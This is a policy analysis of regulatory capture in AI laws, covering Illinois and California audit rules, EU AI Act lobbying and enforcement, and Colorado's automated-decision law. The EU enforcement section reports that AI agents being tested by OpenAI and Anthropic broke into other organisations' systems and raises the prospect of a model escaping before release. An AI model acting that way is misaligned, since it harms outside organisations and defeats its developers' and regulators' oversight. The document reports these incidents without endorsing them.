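Aircraft certification shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a company's own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. During certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA delegated much of the work on MCAS, a system that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. In 2018 and 2019, MCAS acted on false readings in two crashes that killed 346 people.

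A House of Representatives committee later found that several of the authorised employees knew of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, with results he called catastrophic. None of them told the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that tightened the FAA's control over such employees and penalised interference with their work. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

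The auditors in Illinois and California will be more independent than Boeing's staff were, because they will not be employees of the developer. But they will still know only what the developer shows them, often on its premises, as will the outside evaluators whom some AI companies have offered to place in their offices. The FAA at least had its own engineers and decades of experience, whereas in Illinois the emergency management agency and the Attorney General will receive the audit reports.

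### Which protections the new laws contain

Set beside the Gujarat reform, the three American acts lack the strongest protections.

| | Gujarat reform | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | Developer | Assessed company, if it wants one | Audited company |
| Who pays | Common pool | Developer | Assessed company | Audited company |
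| Pay that depends on the result | No, but a bonus for accuracy | Forbidden | Forbidden | No express rule |
| Repeat checks of the auditor's work | Random | None | None | Possible after a complaint |
| Who gets the report | State regulator | Public and state, with redactions | No rule | Audited company |

The ban on linking pay to results prevents only the most direct kind of pressure. A developer can still pay a strict auditor in full and hire a different one the next year. Illinois doesn't limit how often a developer may switch auditors or stop an auditor from later joining the company. The Act also bans a "financial interest" but doesn't define the term, so an auditor might still be able to sell the same developer other services.

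Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, as supporters can point out, but financial auditing has much stronger safeguards. In 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a board to inspect audit firms, barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required lead auditors to rotate. Illinois has no equivalent of any of these safeguards.

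Publishing the audit reports is the best protection Illinois has. Outsiders will be able to compare the reports, see who signed them and notice an auditor that never finds a fault. A firm that hopes to audit other companies has a reputation to protect. Publication will work better if developers redact little and journalists and researchers read the reports closely.

Supporters of the Californian acts reply that the state must define a qualified auditor before it can require audits. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the committee that no reliable standards for auditors exist. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, described the two acts as a first step towards later audit requirements. This is a good argument for defining auditors first. It doesn't explain why legislators shortened the ban on taking jobs with audited companies, since enforcing a longer ban would have needed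 no new expertise.

Some supporters of audits also want to change who pays for them. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. Illinois could do this fairly easily, because SB 315 already makes large developers share the agency's costs of running the Act. If ten audits cost $1 million each, the agency could collect $10 million from the developers and assign each an auditor at random. The agency would have to exclude auditors with conflicts of interest, so a small pool would make the assignments less random. But even if only two qualified firms remained, the agency would choose between them, so the developer couldn't pick the more lenient one.

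Legislators would have to amend the Act first. The agency can recommend changes in its first annual report, which is due on 1 January 2029, after at most one round of audits.

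## The European Union: critical-risk duties inside a broad law

The European Union put its critical-risk rules into the AI Act, a 2024 law that also bans some uses of AI and regulates others, such as hiring and lending. One part of the Act applies to perhaps a dozen developers of the most capable models, while other parts apply to a far larger number of ordinary businesses.

Companies lobbied on both parts, and enough of their requests are public to compare them with the drafts. The EU has since delayed the rules for ordinary businesses, but the rules for the most capable models became enforceable on schedule in August 2026.

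### Four sets of rules

The Act's bans apply to everyone. They cover, for example, AI systems that manipulate people or unfairly score them in ways that threaten their rights. Since 2 December 2026 they have also covered systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

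The rules for "high-risk" uses are sectoral protections. An annex lists these uses, which include screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and marking exams. A company that sells such a system must manage its risks, check the data used to train it, document how it works and allow for human oversight. From December 2027, some of the organisations that use these systems must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

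The other two sets of rules concern general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Systemic risk is broader than critical risk because it includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and because the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

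| Rules | Whom they bind | Official estimate | In application | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Everyone | None | February 2025; sexual-image ban December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| High-risk uses | Sellers and users of listed systems | 5% to 15% of AI applications | December 2027 and August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| All general-purpose models | Their developers | None | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
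| Models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | "A handful of companies" | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

The estimate for high-risk uses comes from the impact assessment that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published with its first draft of the AI Act in 2021. It counts applications, so it is not an estimate of how many firms the rules will bind. The phrase "a handful of companies" is from the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety rules for these models assumed the rules would bind about 5 to 15 developers.

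### Which models have systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. That is a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, but can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, a power with no equivalent in California. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It can consider how many people use the model, how autonomously it acts and what tools it can operate.

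The European rules have no revenue threshold. In 2024 the Commission estimated that training a model at the 10^25 level cost tens of millions of euros, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Small developers may give less detail in their reports and use simpler management structures, but they still have the main duties.

The threshold will cover more firms as computing power gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties limited to the most advanced models. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. Raising it would spare small entrants, but it would also exempt large developers' less advanced models.

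### The safety chapter of the Code of Practice

The Act's main duties for developers of models with systemic risk are to test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. A Code of Practice gives the details, with its safety rules set out in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another adequate way, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

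OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must examine at least four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines measurable levels of capability and says what protections each level requires. It then tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable, allowing a safety margin.

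Suppose a developer's framework requires stronger protections for any model that can break into a well-defended network unaided. Its new model gets most of the way in tests. The developer cannot simply record that the model failed, because the tests may have missed some of its abilities and later training may add more. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the developer must strengthen its protections or hold the model back.

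As in California, the developer sets its own limits. But the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, receives the framework and a report on each model, both with almost no redactions. It can also evaluate a model itself, require stronger protections and have a model withdrawn from the market. No American state has given a regulator all of these powers.

Developers must normally bring in independent evaluators before release, although they choose the evaluators themselves, as in Illinois. Exceptions apply to models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and to developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Under the Code, outside researchers also get access after release. A developer may not retaliate against them if they follow the Code's conditions, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

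The deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, which California and New York generally don't require.

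The fines are also much larger than in the American states. A company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million in California. For a developer with €10 million in turnover, the €15 million maximum is more than a year's turnover, though the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

### OpenAI and the high-risk label

The Commission's 2021 draft classified AI systems by their intended use, which left unclear how to treat a model with thousands of possible uses. OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper on the subject in September 2022. TIME magazine obtained the paper through freedom of information requests, and Billy Perrigo described it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023).

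OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that could falsely appear to be human-made. It argued that a duty to label such content would be enough.

The member governments did not immediately accept the first argument. Their December 2022 text extended high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be used in high-risk ways, unless the developer had ruled those uses out. Parliament's June 2023 version and the final Act instead gave these models their own duties. Labelling became mandatory for content that looks human-made, as OpenAI had proposed. According to TIME, legislators also adopted several of the company's other amendments.

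The evidence shows successful lobbying but does not establish capture. OpenAI's actions and intent are well documented, and the text changed in the direction it wanted, but it is less clear that the change went against the public interest. A chatbot that drafts birthday messages doesn't need the same controls as software that rejects job applicants, and the final Act's duties for the most capable models are stricter than anything in the 2021 draft. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against the high-risk label for general-purpose systems, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have been decisive.

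The change did affect who pays for compliance. If the law treats only the use of a model as high-risk, a company that builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model bears most of the cost, and that company is usually much smaller than OpenAI.

### Mistral and the governments

By October 2023, negotiators were close to agreeing on binding rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper that the news site Euractiv published, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

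Euractiv reported that the AI developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had lobbied for this position. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued publicly that the law should regulate products that use AI, not the underlying models. He and his allies also warned that rules for models would entrench the large American companies.

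The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December that kept binding rules for models, backed by fines. The three governments lost on their main demand, though parts of the final Act resemble what they wanted. Developers can use a code of practice to show compliance, and fines began a year after the duties did. The Act also helps Mistral by exempting openly released models from some of the paperwork, unless they have systemic risk.

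This was a clearly deliberate attempt by the companies at capture by weakening, but it mostly failed, because the law still served its purpose of controlling the most capable models. Parliament's June text had required risk controls for all general-purpose models, but the final Act requires them only for models with systemic risk. Negotiators were already moving towards two tiers before the November campaign, so the campaign cannot explain that change.

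Mistral's warning about entrenchment had some merit, because it was a small challenger and a rule covering every model would have burdened it more than OpenAI or Google. But the final Act's safety duties did not apply to most small models. Mistral was also asking for lighter duties for the largest American developers. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which angered some members of Parliament who had heard it argue for European independence.

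### Company influence on the Code

Independent experts drafted the Code between late 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. Two groups that campaign against corporate influence, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025). They found that model developers attended dedicated workshops with the experts, while most other participants had much less access. Google and Meta publicly criticised the drafts, and Meta suggested early in 2025 that it would not sign.

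Some protections became weaker during the drafting:

- Discrimination. In December 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks every signatory had to assess. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, made it optional. The final text requires developers to consider threats to fundamental rights when they identify risks, but discrimination is not one of the four they must always assess.
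- Whistleblowers. The third draft contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report risks. In the final text, this became one of several examples of a healthy risk culture.

Other parts of the final text remained strict, and companies would be unlikely to write such terms for themselves. The text kept outside evaluation before release, and it requires developers to give some outside evaluators access to model versions with the fewest safeguards.

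The evidence fits weak capture by weakening, but doesn't establish it. Companies had privileged access and asked for a lighter Code, and some protections weakened. But nobody has shown that a particular request caused either of the changes above, and the drafters had other reasons to make them. For example, European law already protects some whistleblowers. Developers also needed some way to explain technical constraints to the drafters, though the Commission could have published records of those workshops so that others could respond.

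### The delay for high-risk uses

In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Their request covered both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. That November, the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus.

The final Omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models.

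The Commission's main argument for delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets broad requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and standards turn these into tests a company can carry out. Without the standards, small firms would have struggled most, because they can least afford lawyers to interpret the law. But job applicants and borrowers must now wait 16 more months for protections that Parliament had already approved. Until then, they can still rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data.

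The delay easily meets the first and third parts of the capture test, because companies asked for it and benefited from it. The second part, whether it defeats the law's purpose, is harder to judge, since a pause until the standards are ready serves that purpose but repeated pauses would not. The Omnibus set fixed dates, so a second postponement after the standards are finished would be much stronger evidence of capture.

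The EU delayed the sectoral high-risk rules but not the critical-risk duties. Olson's logic suggested the opposite, since a few rich companies bear the cost of the critical-risk duties. One likely reason is that the sectoral rules burden European manufacturers, banks and software firms, which have influence with their own governments, while the critical-risk duties mainly bind American companies. The cyberattacks by AI agents that summer would also have made it awkward to delay the critical-risk duties.

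### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. In the year before that, it relied on private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and the European Commission still describes these dialogues as its first choice. They can solve problems quickly, but outsiders cannot see whether the regulator is being persuaded or misled.

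The Office also has few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the work on the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. A small team that depends on companies' explanations is vulnerable to the information capture that Wagner described.

Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic immediately tested the Office. During the summer, AI agents that each company was testing broke into other organisations' systems. The companies briefed the Commission before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

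In late August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal talks.

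On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A five-day reporting deadline is of limited use in such cases, because it starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved.

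The companies may also have a legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Code covers risks along the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release, but it only describes how to comply with the Act and cannot extend it. If the exemption covers these tests, Europe's regulator would have little power over a model that escaped before its release.

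By late November, the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to use the Act's full powers, including fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to verify companies' claims about their computing power and test results, because many of the strictest duties depend on what companies declare.

Slow progress so far is not evidence of capture. The Commission was also slow when it began enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recounts that the Commission opened several early cases, none of which led to a fine in the first year. It fined the social network X in December 2025, two years after opening that case.

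Political pressure could still weaken enforcement. Soares reports that President Trump threatened to make the EU pay "a very big price" after Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law. If the Commission spared a developer for fear of American tariffs, the public would lose protection. But calling this capture would require evidence that the company had sought the threat.

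### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

Critics of the AI Act often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It applies to organisations of almost any size that handle Europeans' personal data, and many of its costs are fixed. Two studies examined its effects on competition.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring visitors. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%, and concentration among the vendors had risen by 17%.

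Concentration can rise even if no vendor gains a customer. Suppose three vendors have 50, 30 and 20 customers, and the smallest loses half of its 20. The largest vendor's share rises from 50% to about 56%, and the sum of the squared market shares, the usual measure of concentration, rises by 14%. Concentration rose in a similar way after the GDPR, because websites that dropped vendors were more likely to keep the large ones, particularly those owned by Google and Facebook.

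Overall vendor use and concentration had returned to about their earlier levels by the end of 2018, although the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The study measured how many websites used a vendor, not how much they paid. Websites outside Europe were also affected, so the researchers had no clean comparison group.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues (2022) found larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that users' benefit from apps would fall by about a third in the long run.

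The drop in new apps matters more than the exits, because many of the apps that left had few users. Developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, so if half as many appear, users lose some future successes along with the failures. But the estimate of users' losses depends on the model's assumptions, and it doesn't subtract the value of better privacy. Some apps may have left because they misused data, and pushing out such apps was part of the law's purpose. Google also changed its store policies in this period, so the law's effect is hard to isolate.

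These studies are evidence that a broad law with fixed costs can favour large firms. They do not show that large firms captured the GDPR, because Google and Facebook had lobbied to soften it.

The lesson applies best to the AI Act's high-risk rules, which also bind small companies. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company without the required quality-management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. For a supplier with €2 million in annual revenue, that is 10% to 17% of the year's revenue.

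The comparison with the GDPR is weak for the duties on models with systemic risk. A firm that makes a hiring tool or a phone app doesn't train models at the 10^25 FLOP level, so these duties don't apply to it and give it no reason to leave the market. Among the 5 to 15 developers that do train such models, the smallest will pay the largest share of their revenue to comply. If the threshold stays where it is and hundreds of models cross it, more small developers will face these costs and the comparison will become stronger.

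Even if the threshold rises, the rules could still favor large developers indirectly. In the web-vendor study, website owners who worried about compliance kept the best-known vendors, and businesses that buy AI models might do the same. A bank could choose a large developer's model because the AI Office already supervises that developer, even though the bank's own duties would be the same with a smaller supplier. No comparable study has tested this for AI models.

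## Colorado: a broad law on discrimination by automated decisions

In May 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, an American counterpart to Europe's rules for high-risk AI. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, medical care, schooling, insurance or a public service, and it applied to businesses that make or use them. Its main duties never took effect. The legislature postponed them and then, in May 2026, replaced the act with a narrower one, SB 26-189, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027.

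### What the 2024 act required

Developers of AI systems and the businesses that used them ("deployers") had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination". That term covered unlawful differences in treatment or results based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Courts also apply the reasonable care standard in negligence cases, and a company could meet it even if its system discriminated. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a company that took certain steps was legally presumed to have used reasonable care, though the Attorney General could try to rebut that presumption.

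A developer had to document the system for its customers, publish how it managed the risk of discrimination, and warn its customers and the Attorney General within 90 days if it learned that the system had probably discriminated. Deployers had more to do. An employer that used software to rank job applicants, for example, would have had to:

- run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact;
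- review the system every year for discrimination;
- tell applicants about the system, let rejected ones correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible;
- report any discrimination it found to the Attorney General within 90 days.

Impact assessments can reveal problems that individual appeals miss. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and the software recommends 100 of the men and 60 of the women for interview. A rejected woman knows only her own result, and her appeal might not reveal anything wrong, since the software also rejected 900 men. The employer can see the pattern because it has everyone's results.

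### Delay and replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act despite concerns and called for revisions before it took effect, according to National Law Review's *Rocky Mountain Rewrite* (2026). Businesses criticised its broad risk-management duties and its impact assessments, as Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* reports. Legislators tried and failed to amend the act, and in August 2025 they instead delayed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI then challenged the act in federal court, which blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

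Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Removed |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required | Removed |
| Reporting discrimination to the Attorney General | Within 90 days | Removed |
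| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Required, but a prominent public posting is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons for the decision | The decision and the system's role in it, within 30 days |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Under the 2026 act, the rejected women in the example can correct wrong data about themselves and ask a person to reconsider, but the act doesn't require anyone to compare the results for men and women. People can still sue under older laws against discrimination, and the new act divides fault in those lawsuits between the software's maker and its user. It also generally voids contract terms that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, which protects a small employer from a powerful supplier's standard terms.

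The rewrite fits weak capture, in the form of a weakened law. The 2024 act was meant to prevent discrimination, and legislators removed the duties to look for it, which businesses had criticised. But the evidence that business lobbying caused the change is weaker than in California, where a trade association requested specific edits in a letter. Polis had doubts from the start, and President Trump had criticised the act in an executive order in December 2025. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the 2024 act, also sponsored its replacement, perhaps because he preferred a weaker law to one that might never take effect.

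### The fight over the rules

In early December 2026, only the new act's provisions on rulemaking and funding were in force. The state's Department of Law had adopted detailed rules in late November. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the court to block the act, and the Attorney General may not enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) notes that businesses must nevertheless comply from 1 January.

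The act covers only systems that "materially influence" a decision, meaning that their output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Much of the lobbying over the rules concerned this phrase. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked for a narrower test, citing California's rules, which cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under California's test, an employer might avoid the law by having a manager make the final choice from the software's ranking.

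Colorado's Attorney General did not adopt that test. Under the final rules, a system can materially influence a decision even if the person responsible only reviews its output (Barnes & Thornburg, *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers*, 2026). The rules also expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). The US Chamber of Commerce had asked for at least twelve more months or a grace period (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026), but the start date has not changed.

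### Who obtained an exemption

Both acts treat some groups differently from other businesses.

| Group | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Counted as compliant if state rules on insurers' algorithms applied to them | Same, except in their role as employers |
| Banks and credit unions | Counted as compliant if regulators examined them under suitable AI guidance | No general exemption, but one notice can satisfy both federal and state law |
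| Health-care bodies | Exempt for low-risk recommendations that a clinician had to act on | Exempt from most duties, except as employers |
| Employers with fewer than 50 staff | Excused from the risk programme, assessments and public statement, on conditions | No exemption |

An exemption can create a rent, depending on what other rules the exempt business must follow. Suppose a bank and an online lender each handle 100,000 loan applications a year, and complying with the state law costs $5 per application. If only the bank is exempt and it has no similar duty elsewhere, it saves $500,000 a year that its rival must pay. It can keep the money as profit or use it to undercut the online lender. But if a federal regulator already makes the bank do the same work, the exemption only saves it from paying twice. If the federal rule requires less and costs $3 per application, the bank still spends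 $2 less per application than its rival, or $200,000 less a year.

The 2024 act's clause for banks was mostly harmless, because the federal guidance had to be about as strict as the act. The 2026 clause is fairer to online lenders because it applies to every creditor. Under *Senate Bill 26-189*, a federal credit notice replaces the state notice only if it also contains what Colorado requires. The lender must still offer human review.

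At a hearing in October, financial institutions supported a further exemption for consumer reports and complained that the state rules could duplicate federal credit law. Consumer advocates warned against weakening people's rights (Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026)). The lenders were partly right, because federal law already makes them give reasons for refusing credit. But it doesn't give borrowers a general right to have a person reconsider the decision, so a full exemption would remove that protection.

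Insurers have a reasonable case for their exemption. A separate Colorado law forbids them from using algorithms to discriminate unfairly and requires them to manage that risk, which is more than the 2026 act requires of anyone else. However, their customers may not get the same explanations or human review. The act allows but doesn't require the state's insurance commissioner to write rules on notices.

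The health-care exemption looks more like a rent. It applies to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, including health insurers and most hospitals. HIPAA protects the confidentiality of medical records but doesn't cover whether an algorithm treats patients fairly. Other laws forbid discrimination in health care, but the exemption applies whether or not they provide equivalent protection. Exempt organisations must still notify patients in general terms that they use advanced technology, and must explain how they use automated systems to decide on financial assistance.

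To qualify for the exemption, a health-care provider must also operate from a location in Colorado. A Utah clinic that treats patients in Denver by video must therefore meet the full duties from which a Denver clinic is exempt. A rule that burdens only outside competitors is a typical form of capture by exclusion, but proving capture would require evidence that Colorado's providers sought this clause to gain an advantage. The burden is also probably too small to keep many out-of-state clinics away.

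Small employers lost their exemption, but this matters less than it appears because the rewrite also removed the duties they had been exempt from. Large companies gained the most relief. California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January, apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), which leaves out many small firms.

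### The argument for concentrating on critical risk

National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* contrasts Colorado's broad approach with laws on frontier models and on particular products such as chatbots. One argument for a narrow law is that regulators have little time. Colorado's legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post, or about 800 hours of work, to carry out the 2026 act in its first budget year. If 10,000 businesses use covered systems, the department can give each less than five minutes that year. If it oversaw only ten frontier developers, it could give each 80 hours.

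The comparison exaggerates the problem, because the department already has other consumer-protection staff and can investigate complaints without inspecting every business. But only the Attorney General can enforce the act's duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. California's Department of Justice, by comparison, asked for eight staff to enforce SB 53 against a handful of developers.

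A broad law also gives many sectors a reason to lobby. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups pressed Colorado's Attorney General to change his rules. Exempting one sector removes an opponent but gives the next sector an argument for equal treatment. As exemptions accumulate, the law protects fewer people, and the businesses it still covers have more reason to resent it. A critical-risk law gives fewer groups a reason to lobby, although those groups are rich and can concentrate their lobbying on a single bill.

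### Harms that a narrow law misses

Supporters of broad laws reply that unfair decisions harm people every day, while critical-risk laws such as SB 53 concern events that may never happen and do not address biased hiring.

In a well-known example from health care, American hospitals used software to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated high costs as a sign of poor health. Hospitals and doctors had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated how ill the Black patients were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who reported this in *Science* in 2019, calculated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

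The researchers found the bias by comparing thousands of patients' records, which no single patient could have done. This strongly supports the assessments that Colorado dropped. It also makes the health-care exemption harder to defend, since a Colorado hospital using similar software would be exempt from most of the 2026 act.

Frequent harms and rare ones can be equally serious on average. If a broad law prevents 2,000 unfair decisions a year that would each cost someone $5,000, it saves $10 million a year. A critical-risk law that reduces the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points also saves an average of $10 million a year. Nobody knows the real figures well enough to choose between the two laws this way. States can also pass both kinds, as California and Illinois have done by adopting separate measures on automated employment decisions. Each law can then have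 its own thresholds and regulator, and a concession to one sector on hiring rules doesn't weaken the rules on catastrophes. The two laws would still compete for public money and skilled staff.

### Evidence on costs and benefits

The evidence on costs in Colorado comes mostly from businesses. AFSA (2026), a lenders' trade association, reported one member's estimate that complying with the rules for adverse employment decisions alone would take four to six months and cost over $200,000. That is more than a tenth of annual revenue for a business that takes in $2 million a year. But the estimate comes from an opponent of the rules and covers one company, and a small employer that buys ready-made software would probably spend much less. Crenshaw complained that the Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of its own. Anyone could have requested a cost-benefit analysis within five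 days after the proposed rules were published, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

Some evidence on benefits comes from New York City, which has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools since 2023. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers there and found that only 18 had published an audit. The law applied only to tools that largely replaced human judgement, and employers decided for themselves whether theirs did, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law. The result suggests that requiring assessments achieves little if companies can easily decide that the law doesn't apply to them, and it supports Colorado's broader test of influence.

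Colorado's own records will provide little evidence of whether its law reduces discrimination. From January 2028, the Attorney General must report each year the number of cases brought and the number of companies given time to fix a violation. The report doesn't have to cover how automated decisions differ by race or sex, and companies no longer have to measure those differences.

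## Licensed professions and drivers: laws that reserve work for people

Colorado lets employers and lenders use software for important decisions, as long as people can ask for human review. Some other laws and bills require a person to do the work. Illinois lets only licensed professionals provide therapy, New York legislators considered limits on chatbots that give medical or legal advice, and unions in several states want a human in every driverless truck or taxi.

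The incumbents here are workers, who can lobby through their existing associations and unions. A rule that protects their jobs can also be good policy if the AI system is dangerous, because patients and road users may benefit from it.

### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, expressly including therapy by internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals include psychologists, clinical social workers, counsellors and marriage therapists. The definition leaves out physicians, so it is unclear how the act treats psychiatrists.

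Licensed therapists may use AI to schedule appointments, send bills, keep therapy notes and find referrals. To use it on a recorded or transcribed session, they must explain its purpose in writing and get the client's consent. Clicking to accept general terms of use doesn't count as consent. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Therapists may not let AI make treatment decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states.

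The act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people who have lived with mental illness or addiction, and public self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. After a hearing, the state can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm.

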